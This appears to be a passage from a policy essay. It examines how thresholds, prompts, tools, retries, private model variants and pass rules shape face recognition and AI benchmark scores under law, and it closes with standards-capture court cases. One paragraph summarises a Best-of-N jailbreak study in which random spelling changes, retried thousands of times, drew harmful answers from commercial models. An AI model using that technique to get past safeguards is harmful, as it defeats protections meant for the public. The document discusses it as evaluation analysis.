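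No statute sets the threshold. According to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the Home Office issues no guidance on it, and one chief constable sets it for all forces on behalf of the council. The organisation that wants more leads therefore also decides how many false matches to accept.

A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes the replacement, Idemia's algorithm, as intended for a new national matching service. Hanson wrote that it "can be used" with no statistically significant bias, which is a claim about some of its settings. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), on November 4, the Home Office dropped that qualification and called the algorithm "without bias". The laboratory had found large gaps between groups at one high threshold, so the later claim is not true of every setting. In a letter published by UK Parliament,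 a parliamentary committee asked whether police would be restricted to the settings without significant bias or could use the others as well.

The government plans to require independent testing for bias and to create a watchdog that could seek a court order against police forces that break the rules. Forces can roll out the new algorithm from 2027. A force could pass the test at one threshold and run searches at another unless the planned code of practice ties the permitted threshold to the tested one.

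Official reporting on live face recognition, which scans passers-by, is already better. The government table *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists the threshold, the number of faces seen and the number of alerts for each deployment. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, the system scanned 2,038 faces at a threshold of 0.64 and raised no alerts. A reader can't compare that 0.64 with Cognitec's 0.80 or Idemia's 3,052, because each algorithm has its own scale. A law that covers several suppliers therefore has to limit the false positive rate instead of the threshold.

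The limit also needs to specify what errors are divided by. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of 2,077 live alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct. The ten errors are about 0.5 percent of alerts, but POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 percent, which divides the errors by all the faces the cameras scanned. Both figures are correct, but a supplier would naturally advertise the smaller one.

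### Prompts, tools and computing budgets

A language model's score depends on how the test is set up, though no single setting plays the role of a face recognition threshold. The prompt is the text that gives the model its instructions. The model may also have tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. The computing budget limits how long it can work before answering, and a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, controls what happens to its drafts.

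Changing the prompt can affect a score less than people expect on a large test and more on a small one. In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked two OpenAI models 198 graduate-level science questions, 100 times each per prompt. Asking politely instead of giving an order greatly changed the results on individual questions, but the changes largely cancelled out over the whole set. The definition of success had a larger effect, as a model scored much lower when it had to answer a question correctly all 100 times than when it only needed to be right in a majority of attempts.

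Tools can make a much larger difference. The Chinese company Moonshot published three scores for one model in *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025). On the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, the model scored 23.9 percent without tools and 44.9 percent with them. It scored 51.0 percent when it used tools, made eight parallel attempts and combined them into one answer. If a law had set a pass mark of 40 percent on that exam, the model would have failed without tools and passed with them.

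Scaffolds also change scores on programming tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, and 80.2 percent with extra computing. For the higher score, the model wrote several repairs for each fault, the scaffold discarded those that broke existing tests, and another model chose among the rest. This is a legitimate way to use a model, and a customer who pays for the extra computing might benefit from it, but someone using the ordinary service would not.

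Even the computer that runs a test can change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which models carry out tasks through a computer's command line. The experimenters changed only how much memory and processing power each task could use, and scores differed by six percentage points between the tightest and most generous limits. A gap that size could easily decide whether a product is legal, yet few legislators would think to specify the test machine's memory.

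Published scores for OpenAI's o3 varied with both the computing budget and the version tested. In December 2024 the non-profit ARC Prize tested a preview of the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. The preview scored 75.7 percent on a modest computing budget and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize tested the released model the following April, and that model scored 41 percent at the low setting and 53 percent at the medium one (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). OpenAI confirmed that the release was a different model from the preview. A rule that accepted any published score for "o3" could therefore have credited the product with more than twice the score that customers got at the low setting.

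People outside the company often cannot tell which of these causes explains a difference in scores. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower on a benchmark than the company initially implied*, reports that OpenAI had announced a score above 25 percent for o3 on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The research group Epoch AI later measured about 10 percent for the released model. Because OpenAI's settings were not on record, Epoch could only suggest that the company might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing or a different subset of the problems.

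### Several tries at one question

Researchers often let a model try each problem several times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. If a model solves a certain problem 30 percent of the time and its tries are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − 0.30)^k.

If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, and one success is enough, its expected score is 30 percent with one try, 83 percent with five and 97 percent with ten. The score more than triples between one try and ten, even though the model is no better at the problem.

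Pass@k is an average over all the problems in a benchmark, so a model's pass@1 doesn't determine its pass@10. Suppose one model has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on any try, while another always solves 30 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 30 percent, but with ten tries the first model's score rises to 97 percent and the second's stays at 30. A law that compared one company's pass@10 with another's pass@1 could rank their models in either order for reasons unrelated to quality.

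Testers usually estimate pass@k from a larger number of tries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed running the model n times on a problem, counting the c successes and calculating

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k tries drawn from the n are all failures. With ten tries and three successes, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53 percent. On their set of programming problems, OpenAI's early Codex model solved 28.8 percent with a single try and 70.2 percent when it had 100.

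Whether a law should use pass@k depends on whether someone can recognise the successful try. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks can discard 99 bad programs and keep the one that works. A person who asks a chatbot where to vote can't do that, because someone who could pick out the correct answer wouldn't need to ask. For such uses, the chance that all k tries succeed is more informative. A chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time has a pass@3 of 99.9 percent but answers correctly three times in a row only 73 percent of the time.

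*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of reliability in simulated customer service. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks overall. In the retail setting, its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was under 25 percent. Newer models do much better, but a shop's customers would still care more about the chance that all eight attempts succeed than the chance that at least one does.

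For harmful requests, pass@k is the cautious measure, since an attacker can keep trying. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of complying at least once in 100 independent tries, even though its refusal rate would seem to pass a strict rule. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by randomly changing the spelling and capitalization of forbidden requests. With up to 10,000 variations per request, they got harmful answers from GPT-4o on 89 percent of the requests and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 78 percent.

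Face recognition tests can also involve second tries. In the Cognitec test, the National Physical Laboratory re-examined 28 photographs whose results seemed anomalous, marked the position of the eyes by hand and used the results of the corrected searches. This was a fair choice because police can do the same, and the laboratory disclosed it. If all 28 had been searches for people in the database and had counted as misses, the true positive rate without a threshold would have been about 99.1 percent instead of 99.9. The product would still have met a 98 percent pass mark, but a similar drop could fail a product closer to the mark.

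### Private attempts and the version that counts

Retrying with a different version of the product is harder to detect than retrying with the same one, because outsiders may never learn that the other versions existed. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The operator turns the votes into a score for each model.

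The researchers analysed about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. They identified private test versions partly by prompting anonymous models to name their developer. They found 27 from Meta, the most of any company, and ten from Google. The companies could withhold the scores of versions they did not release.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method. They submitted two identical copies of one small model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was due to chance, and a company that published only the higher score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The expected gain from publishing only the best score depends on the number of attempts and the spread of the scores.

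Access to the site's data gave some companies another advantage. The researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 percent. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture containing 70 percent arena data, its win rate on a related automated test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The operator objected that gains on the automated test might not carry over to human votes in the arena.

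The operator, LMArena, rejected the charge of unfairness in a published reply. It argued that any provider could submit private versions and that a company which tested more of them was not cheating the others. It also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that the released model keeps collecting new votes. This answers part of the criticism, because new votes will gradually lower the score of a version that did well through luck. But they do not remove the advantage of having tried 27 styles of answer and kept the one voters liked best, which lawmakers may or may not want to reward.

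The safeguard works only if the released model is the one on the leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. The model that people could download was different. LMArena changed its policies and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It then added the downloadable model, which placed about 32nd. Wiggers reported in *Meta's vanilla Maverick AI model ranks below rivals on a popular chat benchmark* (2025) that it ranked below several models that were already months old.

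Both versions were called Llama 4 Maverick, so a rule that named only the product would have let Meta qualify with one and deliver the other. A rule would need to name the exact build, require a fresh test after the company has chosen a version, and make the company disclose how many versions it tried.

### The interface and the safeguards

Two people can test the same version of a model through different products. A chatbot's website may add hidden instructions, web search and filters that block certain answers. The developer interface, which other companies use to build the model into their own software, may leave some of these out. Testers often prefer the developer interface because a program can send thousands of questions through it.

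The choice between testing a chatbot through its developer interface or its website became a point of dispute before the November 2026 elections in the United States. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The non-profit said it got comparable results through the website.

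If the web results were similar, the interface explains little of Claude's error rate in this test. But if a law didn't specify the interface, Anthropic's objection would still have force in court, since the company could argue that the testers had measured a product voters never see. A company could argue the opposite when the developer interface gave the better score. For a rule about voting information, the sensible choice is to test the website or app that voters use, with its default settings. For a rule about software that hospitals build on the same model, it would be to test the developer interface together with whatever the hospital's supplier has added.

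Developers who want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon sometimes test a version trained not to refuse, as Anthropic describes in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). Testing the ordinary version would reveal very little, because a model that refuses every dangerous question scores zero on a test of dangerous knowledge, however much it knows.

A model's score can differ greatly with and without its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86 percent of the time without the new filters and 4.4 percent of the time with them. Both numbers are valid. The lower one estimates how often attacks would succeed against the protected product, and the higher one estimates how often they would succeed if the filters failed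 or someone stole the model.

A law that requires only "the" attack success rate would let the company report 4.4 percent. That is reasonable if the law regulates the service on sale, but not if it sets how securely the company must store the model. China's standard avoids this ambiguity by testing the model before any filtering, but it leaves out the useful protection that filtering provides. A regulator who wants to know about both risks has to require scores with and without filtering.

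### What companies announce

Companies can also choose which results to advertise after testing. Two suppliers' announcements about NIST's face recognition programme show how many ways a supplier can rank first.

In September 2025 the American company ROC called itself the "#1 Western vendor" for investigative searches with photographs from immigration lanes and traveller kiosks. It claimed the same title in two one-to-one border tests, where it ranked third in the world. For side views it reported the second-lowest error rate among Western vendors, and it said its searches were the fastest of any vendor. NIST doesn't divide its tables into Western and other companies. According to ROC, the programme covered 24 datasets, and a good supplier that can choose the dataset, task, region and measure can almost always find a category to lead.

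Eleven months later IDEMIA Public Security announced that it was first in "most" of the one-to-many scenarios. It named the ones it led, which were all the mugshot types and the visa-border searches, but did not list the others. It also reported that its visa-border errors had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 submission. That could mean a fall from 10 percent to under 6, or from 0.5 percent to under 0.3, and only the second would meet a 98 percent pass mark.

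The two announcements can both be true, because they describe different dates and partly different tests. But IDEMIA also presents its ranking as a legal assurance. It cites a "top tier" position for fairness in false positives and tells customers they can be confident that they "comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world". A ranking only compares suppliers with one another, so it can't establish compliance with a law that requires a certain error rate, let alone one that also regulates data, record-keeping and human oversight.

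A police force or regulator that reads only the announcements will see each supplier's best categories. NIST publishes the rest, so this is easy to fix with a rule requiring the supplier to file its complete results for the exact version on sale. For private tests of language models, there may be no public record to check, so the duty to report has to cover every run that the company or its contractor made to comply.

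### Settings a rule must fix or require to be reported

Some of these settings are too technical or change too quickly to be written into a statute, but an agency could specify them in a test protocol. If neither the statute nor the protocol specifies a setting, the company should have to report its choice with the score.

| Setting | What to fix | What to report if the rule leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
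| Operating threshold | A maximum false positive rate and its denominator | The threshold in the test and in actual use, with both error rates for each group |
| Mix of people or tasks | The share of each group or type of task | Separate results and numbers of cases |
| Length of the candidate list | How many candidates may contain the right answer | Results for the top candidate and for the full list |
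| Failed or corrected inputs | Whether a failure counts as an error and who may correct it | The number of failures, corrections and repeated searches |
| Prompt | The exact wording and any examples | The full prompt and the others tried |
| Tools and scaffold | Permitted tools and the method for choosing an answer | Scores with and without them |
| Computing budget | Limits on time, length of output and machine resources | The budget used and its cost per task |
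| Number of tries | One try, at least one success in k, or success in all k | The number of tries and the single-try score |
| Version | The exact build, tested afresh after the company has chosen it | Every version tested for compliance, including private ones |
| Interface | The website, app or developer interface that the affected people use | Any differences from the product on sale |
| Safeguards | On, off or both | Which safeguards were active |
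| Publication | All categories in the test | The complete results, including withdrawn and failed runs |

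## What "any", "every" and "average" do to the chance of passing

A law can fix every setting of a test and still leave open how many of the listed conditions a system has to pass. Suppose a law lists eight conditions and sets a pass mark of 98 percent. A weak system has a 20 percent chance of reaching the pass mark in each condition, and a good system has a 95 percent chance. If the results are independent, so that one says nothing about another, the chance of being legal depends only on the chance p of passing one condition, the number of conditions k and the joining word:

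- "Any": 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula as for pass@k
- "Every": p^k
- "At least m": the sum of C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j) for every j from m to k, where C(k, j) counts combinations as before

Under "any", the weak system is illegal only if it fails all eight conditions, which has a probability of 0.8^8, or about 17 percent. It therefore passes about 83 percent of the time. Under "every", it must pass all eight, which has a probability of 0.2^8, or about one in 390,000.

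Virginia's statute used the words "one or more", and the state's purchasing office later asked for at least three datasets in search tests. In this example, the weak system has a 17 percent chance of passing no condition, a 34 percent chance of passing exactly one and a 29 percent chance of passing exactly two. Its chance of passing three or more is therefore 20 percent, about the same as its chance of passing if the law had named a single condition.

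The good system almost always passes under "any" or "at least three". Under "every", its chance of passing is 0.95^8, or 66 percent, so the law bans it about a third of the time. It would need a 99.4 percent chance in each to have a 95 percent chance of passing all eight.

Under an "at least seven of eight" rule, the good system passes 94 percent of the time and the weak one about once in 12,000. But a company can pass while failing one condition completely, and that condition could be the night-time street footage that police most need the software for.

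### Where the chances come from

These chances can come from luck in the choice of test items. If a laboratory tests on 1,000 random images per condition, a system with a true accuracy of just over 97.5 percent has a 20 percent chance of scoring at least 98 percent, and a system with a true accuracy of 98.6 percent has a 95 percent chance. The weak system is only about half a point short and would usually fail a bigger test. With 10,000 images per condition, its chance of passing each condition drops to about 0.1 percent, and its chance of passing under an "any" rule is less than 1 percent.

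Testing on more images does not stop a system from passing an "any" rule if it really is more accurate in some conditions than in others. A system with a true accuracy of 99 percent on studio portraits and 80 percent everywhere else would still pass because of its score on the portraits.

Real conditions are rarely independent either. Software that does well when it searches 1.6 million mugshots will probably do well when it searches 12 million. A simple way to model this is to suppose that, with probability r, all eight results are the same, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two results is then r, and the formulas become:

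- "Any": r × p + (1 − r) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)
- "Every": r × p + (1 − r) × p^k

With r = 0.5, the weak system's chance of passing under "any" falls from 83 to 52 percent, and the good system's risk of failing under "every" falls from 34 to 19 percent. Correlation makes "any" less lax and "every" less harsh. It also gives the weak system a 10 percent chance of passing under "every", because a system that passes one condition often passes them all. If r is 1, the eight conditions act as a single condition and the joining word makes no difference. A long list of similar datasets therefore protects the public less than its length suggests.

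### Observed scores and confidence bounds

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score s on n independent items as √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 98 percent on 1,000 items has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval of about 97.1 to 98.9 percent.

The true uncertainty is larger when test items come in related groups. Miller measured this with Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about the same passages. Accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, the same effect as removing about nine-tenths of the questions. A face recognition test with many photographs of each person could have the same problem.

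A rule can require either the observed score or its lower confidence bound to reach the pass mark. If it uses the observed score, a system whose true accuracy is exactly 98 percent passes slightly more than half the time on 1,000 items. A one-sided 95 percent lower bound is stricter. The Wilson method, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for a reasoning benchmark, calculates it as

L = [s + z²/(2n) − z√((s(1 − s) + z²/(4n))/n)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.645.

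A system that gets 980 of 1,000 items right has a lower bound of 97.1 percent and fails. To pass, it needs 988 right, which gives a bound of 98.1 percent. The weak system's chance of passing one condition falls from 20 percent to about 0.3 percent, but the good system's chance also falls, from 95 percent to 36 percent.

With 10,000 items, 9,824 right answers are enough to pass a single condition, and the good system passes more than 99 percent of the time. The confidence-bound rule therefore gives a company with a good product a reason to pay for a large test. Under the observed-score rule, a company with a product slightly below the pass mark would prefer a small test, because luck affects the score more when there are fewer items.

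Small tests also need the right formula for the interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a simulation of 80,000 sets of results, each with between 3 and 100 items. The usual intervals, which add and subtract a multiple of the standard error, missed the true value more often than they should have, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well. For example, if a system gets 50 out of 50, the estimated standard error of its score is zero, so the usual method puts the lower bound at 100 percent. The Wilson method puts it at 94.9 percent.

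This matters for rules that require a score for each demographic group. A system with a true accuracy of 98 percent has more than a 5 percent chance of a perfect score on any test with fewer than 149 items. So 60 test searches for a group can't provide strong evidence that the software reaches 98 percent accuracy for that group, even if every search succeeds.

Whether a law should allow for sampling error depends on what the law is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, according to the news site Executive Gov. If a law covers only the fixed set, the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. But people will use the system on other questions and photographs,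 so a safety law usually needs to measure generalized accuracy.

### Why "every" needs no correction for multiple tests

Running more tests normally increases the risk of a false pass. If a system falls just short in all eight conditions and has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing each, it will pass an "any" rule with probability 1 − 0.95^8, or 34 percent. A common remedy is to divide the permitted error by the number of tests. Each condition is then allowed a 5/8 percent (about 0.6 percent) chance of a false pass, which keeps the overall risk below 5 percent.

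An "every" rule doesn't need this correction. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980; published in a journal in 1982) gives the example of upholstery fabric that has to meet nine standards, including ones for strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property separately, with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing it, and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

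Suppose the fabric is unacceptable because it burns too easily. It then passes the flammability test at most 5 percent of the time. Requiring it to pass the other eight tests as well cannot raise that chance, so the probability of passing all nine is at most 5 percent, whether or not the results are independent. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) adds that the actual risk is generally lower.

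Berger showed that the risk comes closest to 5 percent when one property just misses its standard and all the others are very good. Best-case selection is most useful to a company in a similar position, with one bad condition and several excellent ones. But the guarantee requires each separate test to limit false passes to 5 percent, and comparing the observed score with the pass mark doesn't do that. If a system is excellent in seven conditions and its true accuracy in the eighth is just under 98 percent, an "every" rule based on observed scores will pass it about half the time.

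Requiring a system to pass every condition makes a good system more likely to fail unless each test uses more items. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) shows that, when every test must succeed, the designer has to adjust only the risk of wrongly failing a good product. Keeping that risk at 5 percent overall means limiting it to about 0.6 percent for each of the eight conditions. For the good system and the confidence-bound rule, that takes about 7,600 items per condition, compared with about 5,000 if the law named only one condition. Clinical trials have the same trade-off. According to *Sample Size Estimation using a Latent Variable Model* (2019), a trial should need fewer patients if a treatment has to work on at least one outcome than if it has to work on all of them.

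A regulator could reduce wrongful failures by making each test more lenient instead of larger, an option that *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions. For a safety law, the added risk of false passes would outweigh that benefit. If each test allowed a 20 percent risk of a false pass, a system that was excellent in seven conditions and inadequate in one could pass up to 20 percent of the time.

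### The best of several equally good attempts

Berger's result covers a single attempt at a test with several conditions, not repeated attempts. If a system has a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing all eight conditions on each attempt, and the company can try ten times with fresh test items, the chance of at least one wrongful pass is 40 percent.

The expected best score also rises with the number of attempts. If the attempts are equally good and their scores are independent and normally distributed, it exceeds the true average by 0.56 standard deviations for two attempts, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. For 27, the number of private variants Meta tested before Llama 4, the figure would be 2.00, though Meta's variants were probably not equally good. Singh and colleagues use the approximation √(2 ln k) for k attempts, which gives 2.15 for ten and so overstates the gain when there are few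 attempts.

In the running example, the weak system's score in one condition has a standard error of 0.49 points. Its expected score is just over 97.5 percent on one attempt, about 98.1 for the best of five and about 98.3 for the best of ten. A company that reports only its best attempt can therefore expect a passing score for a system that is not good enough.

Public rankings produce the same bias even when nobody tries to exploit it. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of each benchmark's tasks, re-ranked the models and measured how far each winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller number of tasks, they estimated that luck inflates top scores by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points.

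On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks, two models shared the lead at 79.2 percent. Xu and colleagues corrected this score for inflation, lowering it to 78.3 percent, and found that 13 of the 173 models belonged in a top group that could not be ranked from the test results. The leading score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated inflation. When they chose the leader on half of the tasks and checked its score on the other half, their correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

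The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A fresh test of the chosen version removes the bias, but keeping the questions secret does not, because the bias comes from luck rather than advance knowledge of the questions.

### When a selected result still informs the evaluator

An evaluator can sometimes learn more from a selected result than from a random one. In *Strategic sample selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared an evaluator who sees random results with one who sees an equal number of the highest results from a larger set. They found that selection always helps the evaluator for some shapes of the random variation and always harms the evaluator for others.

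Suppose a bad system's scores average 0 and a good system's average 2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator who sees one random score and accepts anything above 1.64 approves the bad system 5 percent of the time and rejects the good one 36 percent of the time. If the company instead runs five tests and shows only the best score, and the evaluator knows this and raises the pass mark to 2.32, the bad system still passes 5 percent of the time, but the good one fails only about 10 percent of the time.

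Selection helps here because the best of five normally distributed scores varies less than a single score, which makes the two systems easier to tell apart. Selection also raises both systems' results, but the higher pass mark corrects for that. Di Tillio and colleagues show that the evaluator would learn a system's quality perfectly if the number of normally distributed attempts grew without limit.

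The advantage disappears with other kinds of variation. If very high scores are more common, as in an exponential distribution, the best of several scores varies more than a single score. With the same averages and a 5 percent risk of approving the bad system, the chance of rejecting the good one rises from 63 percent for one random score to 68 percent for the best of five. For the Gumbel distribution, which lies between these cases, selection adds a constant to every score, and an evaluator who knows the number of attempts can subtract it.

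A statute usually sets a fixed pass mark regardless of how many tests the company ran. If the evaluator in the normal example kept the pass mark at 1.64, the bad system would pass 23 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The good system would almost never fail, so whether the evaluator gained overall would depend on how much worse a false approval was than a false rejection.

In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues considered evaluators who did not know how many results the company had to choose from. This uncertainty tended to reduce the benefit of selection but did not always eliminate it. Even an evaluator who did not expect selection could gain from it if the variation in results was normally distributed and the evidence had to overcome a strong initial preference for rejection. The draft also describes a possible "rat race", in which companies pay for extra tests because evaluators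 expect them to select. But an evaluator may reasonably allow some selection if companies would otherwise refuse to test.

Laboratory evidence is less encouraging for a cautious regulator. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment based on an earlier model by the same economists. Participants playing researchers always benefited from being able to select. Those playing evaluators benefited when they were neutral or leaned towards approval, but lost when they leaned against it. A safety regulator will often lean against approval, so counting on the gain in the 2018 draft would be risky.

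The theory also doesn't support a rule like Virginia's, because the theory treats the results as repeated measurements of one underlying quality. Mugshots and street footage test different abilities, and knowing that a supplier chose its best dataset from eight doesn't show how it would do on the worst.

### How an average hides a failure

An average uses every result, so luck affects it less than it affects the separate scores. With 1,000 items in each of the eight conditions, the weak system has about a 0.3 percent chance of averaging 98 percent, and the good one almost never fails. If every system performed equally well in all conditions, an average would be an excellent rule.

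The trouble comes with an uneven system. Suppose a third system has a true accuracy of 99.5 percent in seven conditions and 90 percent in the eighth. Its average is 98.3, so it will nearly always pass, although it misses one person in ten in the last condition. If the pass mark is T percent and the bad condition has a weight of w in the average, the lowest score that perfect results elsewhere can hide is

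100 − (100 − T)/w.

If eight conditions have equal weight and the average must reach 98 percent, a system can score as low as 84 percent on one of them and still pass. If street footage makes up 5 percent of the test images, the system can pass with a score of 60 percent on that footage, and if it makes up 2 percent, the system can pass with a score of zero. A company can lower the score it needs on a hard condition by persuading the tester to add easy ones, which reduce the hard condition's weight.

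The table compares the three systems under each rule. It assumes independent conditions with 1,000 items each, except in the last row. "Lower bound" means the one-sided 95 percent confidence bound has to reach 98 percent.

| Rule | Weak system passes | Good system fails | Uneven system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, observed score | 83% | Almost never | Almost always |
| Any, lower bound | About 2.5% | About 3% | Almost always |
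| At least three, observed score | 20% | Almost never | Almost always |
| At least seven, observed score | 1 in 12,000 | 6% | Almost always |
| Average, observed score | About 0.3% | Almost never | About 99% |
| Every, observed score | 1 in 390,000 | 34% | Almost never |
| Every, lower bound | Almost never | More than 99.9% | Almost never |
| Every, lower bound, 10,000 items per condition | Almost never | About 1% | Almost never |

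## Who writes the tests, and how companies can steer them

Standards capture occurs when companies control a standard or test that should constrain them. A company that can add easy conditions to a test, or keep hard ones out, has less need to choose among its results afterwards. Capture can happen without anyone falsifying a score or breaking a committee's rules.

Suppose four established suppliers of face recognition software write a test together. Their products find the right person in 98 to 99 percent of studio portraits and in 78 to 84 percent of night-time street images. A newcomer's product scores 97 percent on portraits and 93 percent on street images. If the four set a pass mark of 98 percent on portraits, only the newcomer's product would be illegal. A pass mark of 90 percent on street images would make the newcomer's product the only legal one. The portrait rule sounds stricter,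 and the suppliers could defend it sincerely because they have always tested on portraits.

A company can steer a test most visibly through votes on a committee. It can also lend the staff who write the draft, pay for the research behind it, or supply test images that resemble the ones it trained its model on. The company may also pay the laboratory that runs the test. A laboratory that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient wherever the protocol calls for judgement, such as whether an unreadable photograph counts as a miss.

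### The steel makers' votes

The best evidence that companies do such things comes from older industries. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes an electrical code that many states and cities routinely adopt as law. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wiring, but not plastic conduit. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it. One of the association's expert panels agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting.

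Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. According to the federal appeals court in *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation*, Allied arranged for 155 people to join, including the national sales director's wife, and paid over $100,000 for their fees and expenses. The steel companies recruited 230 voters in all. The proposal lost 394 to 390, so it would have passed easily without the recruits' votes.

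Plastic conduit raised a real safety question, because it can give off toxic fumes when it burns. But none of the recruits spoke at the meeting to explain why they opposed the proposal.

Indian Head sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Companies that lobby the government are immune from that law, even if they want the government to harm a competitor. Allied argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying, since so many governments adopted it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), seven of the nine US Supreme Court justices rejected this defence because the association was a private body and some of its members had an economic interest in restraining competition. Allied had obeyed the association's rules, but the Court held that this alone did not make its conduct lawful, because an association's rules can fail to prevent biased decisions.

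The Supreme Court limited its holding to the standard's effect "of its own force in the marketplace". The jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, before the usual tripling of antitrust damages, for sales it lost because private buyers, insurers and inspectors followed the code. It awarded nothing for sales lost because governments had made the code law. An electrical code has a lot of influence on the market apart from its legal force. An AI benchmark that matters mainly because a statute cites it may have very little, so a company shut out by a rigged benchmark could find it hard to recover its losses.

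### The competitor who interpreted the code

Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer, lost customers because of one letter sent without a vote. It sold a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and its version included a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) boiler code, which 46 states had adopted, required the fuel to stop by the time the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge.

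In early 1971 Hydrolevel won a large customer from McDonnell & Miller, which had dominated the market for decades. A McDonnell & Miller vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin to answer, as they normally would. He treated his answer as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee.

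The answer, on ASME stationery, warned that a device with a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This did not follow from the code, because a manufacturer could place the device high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME wrote in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but added a warning James had suggested. Customers continued to resist the product. ASME later investigated and concluded that its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

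In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law because Hardin had appeared to speak for the society, even if ASME had not approved the scheme or gained from it. The majority reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that a narrower rule would reward it for not knowing what its officials did. Three justices dissented, objecting that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer now exposed a non-profit society to crippling damages.

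Whoever interprets an AI test has the same kind of power over it. Virginia's law left someone to decide which datasets were "relevant", and an official who decided this could admit or exclude a product without changing the statute.

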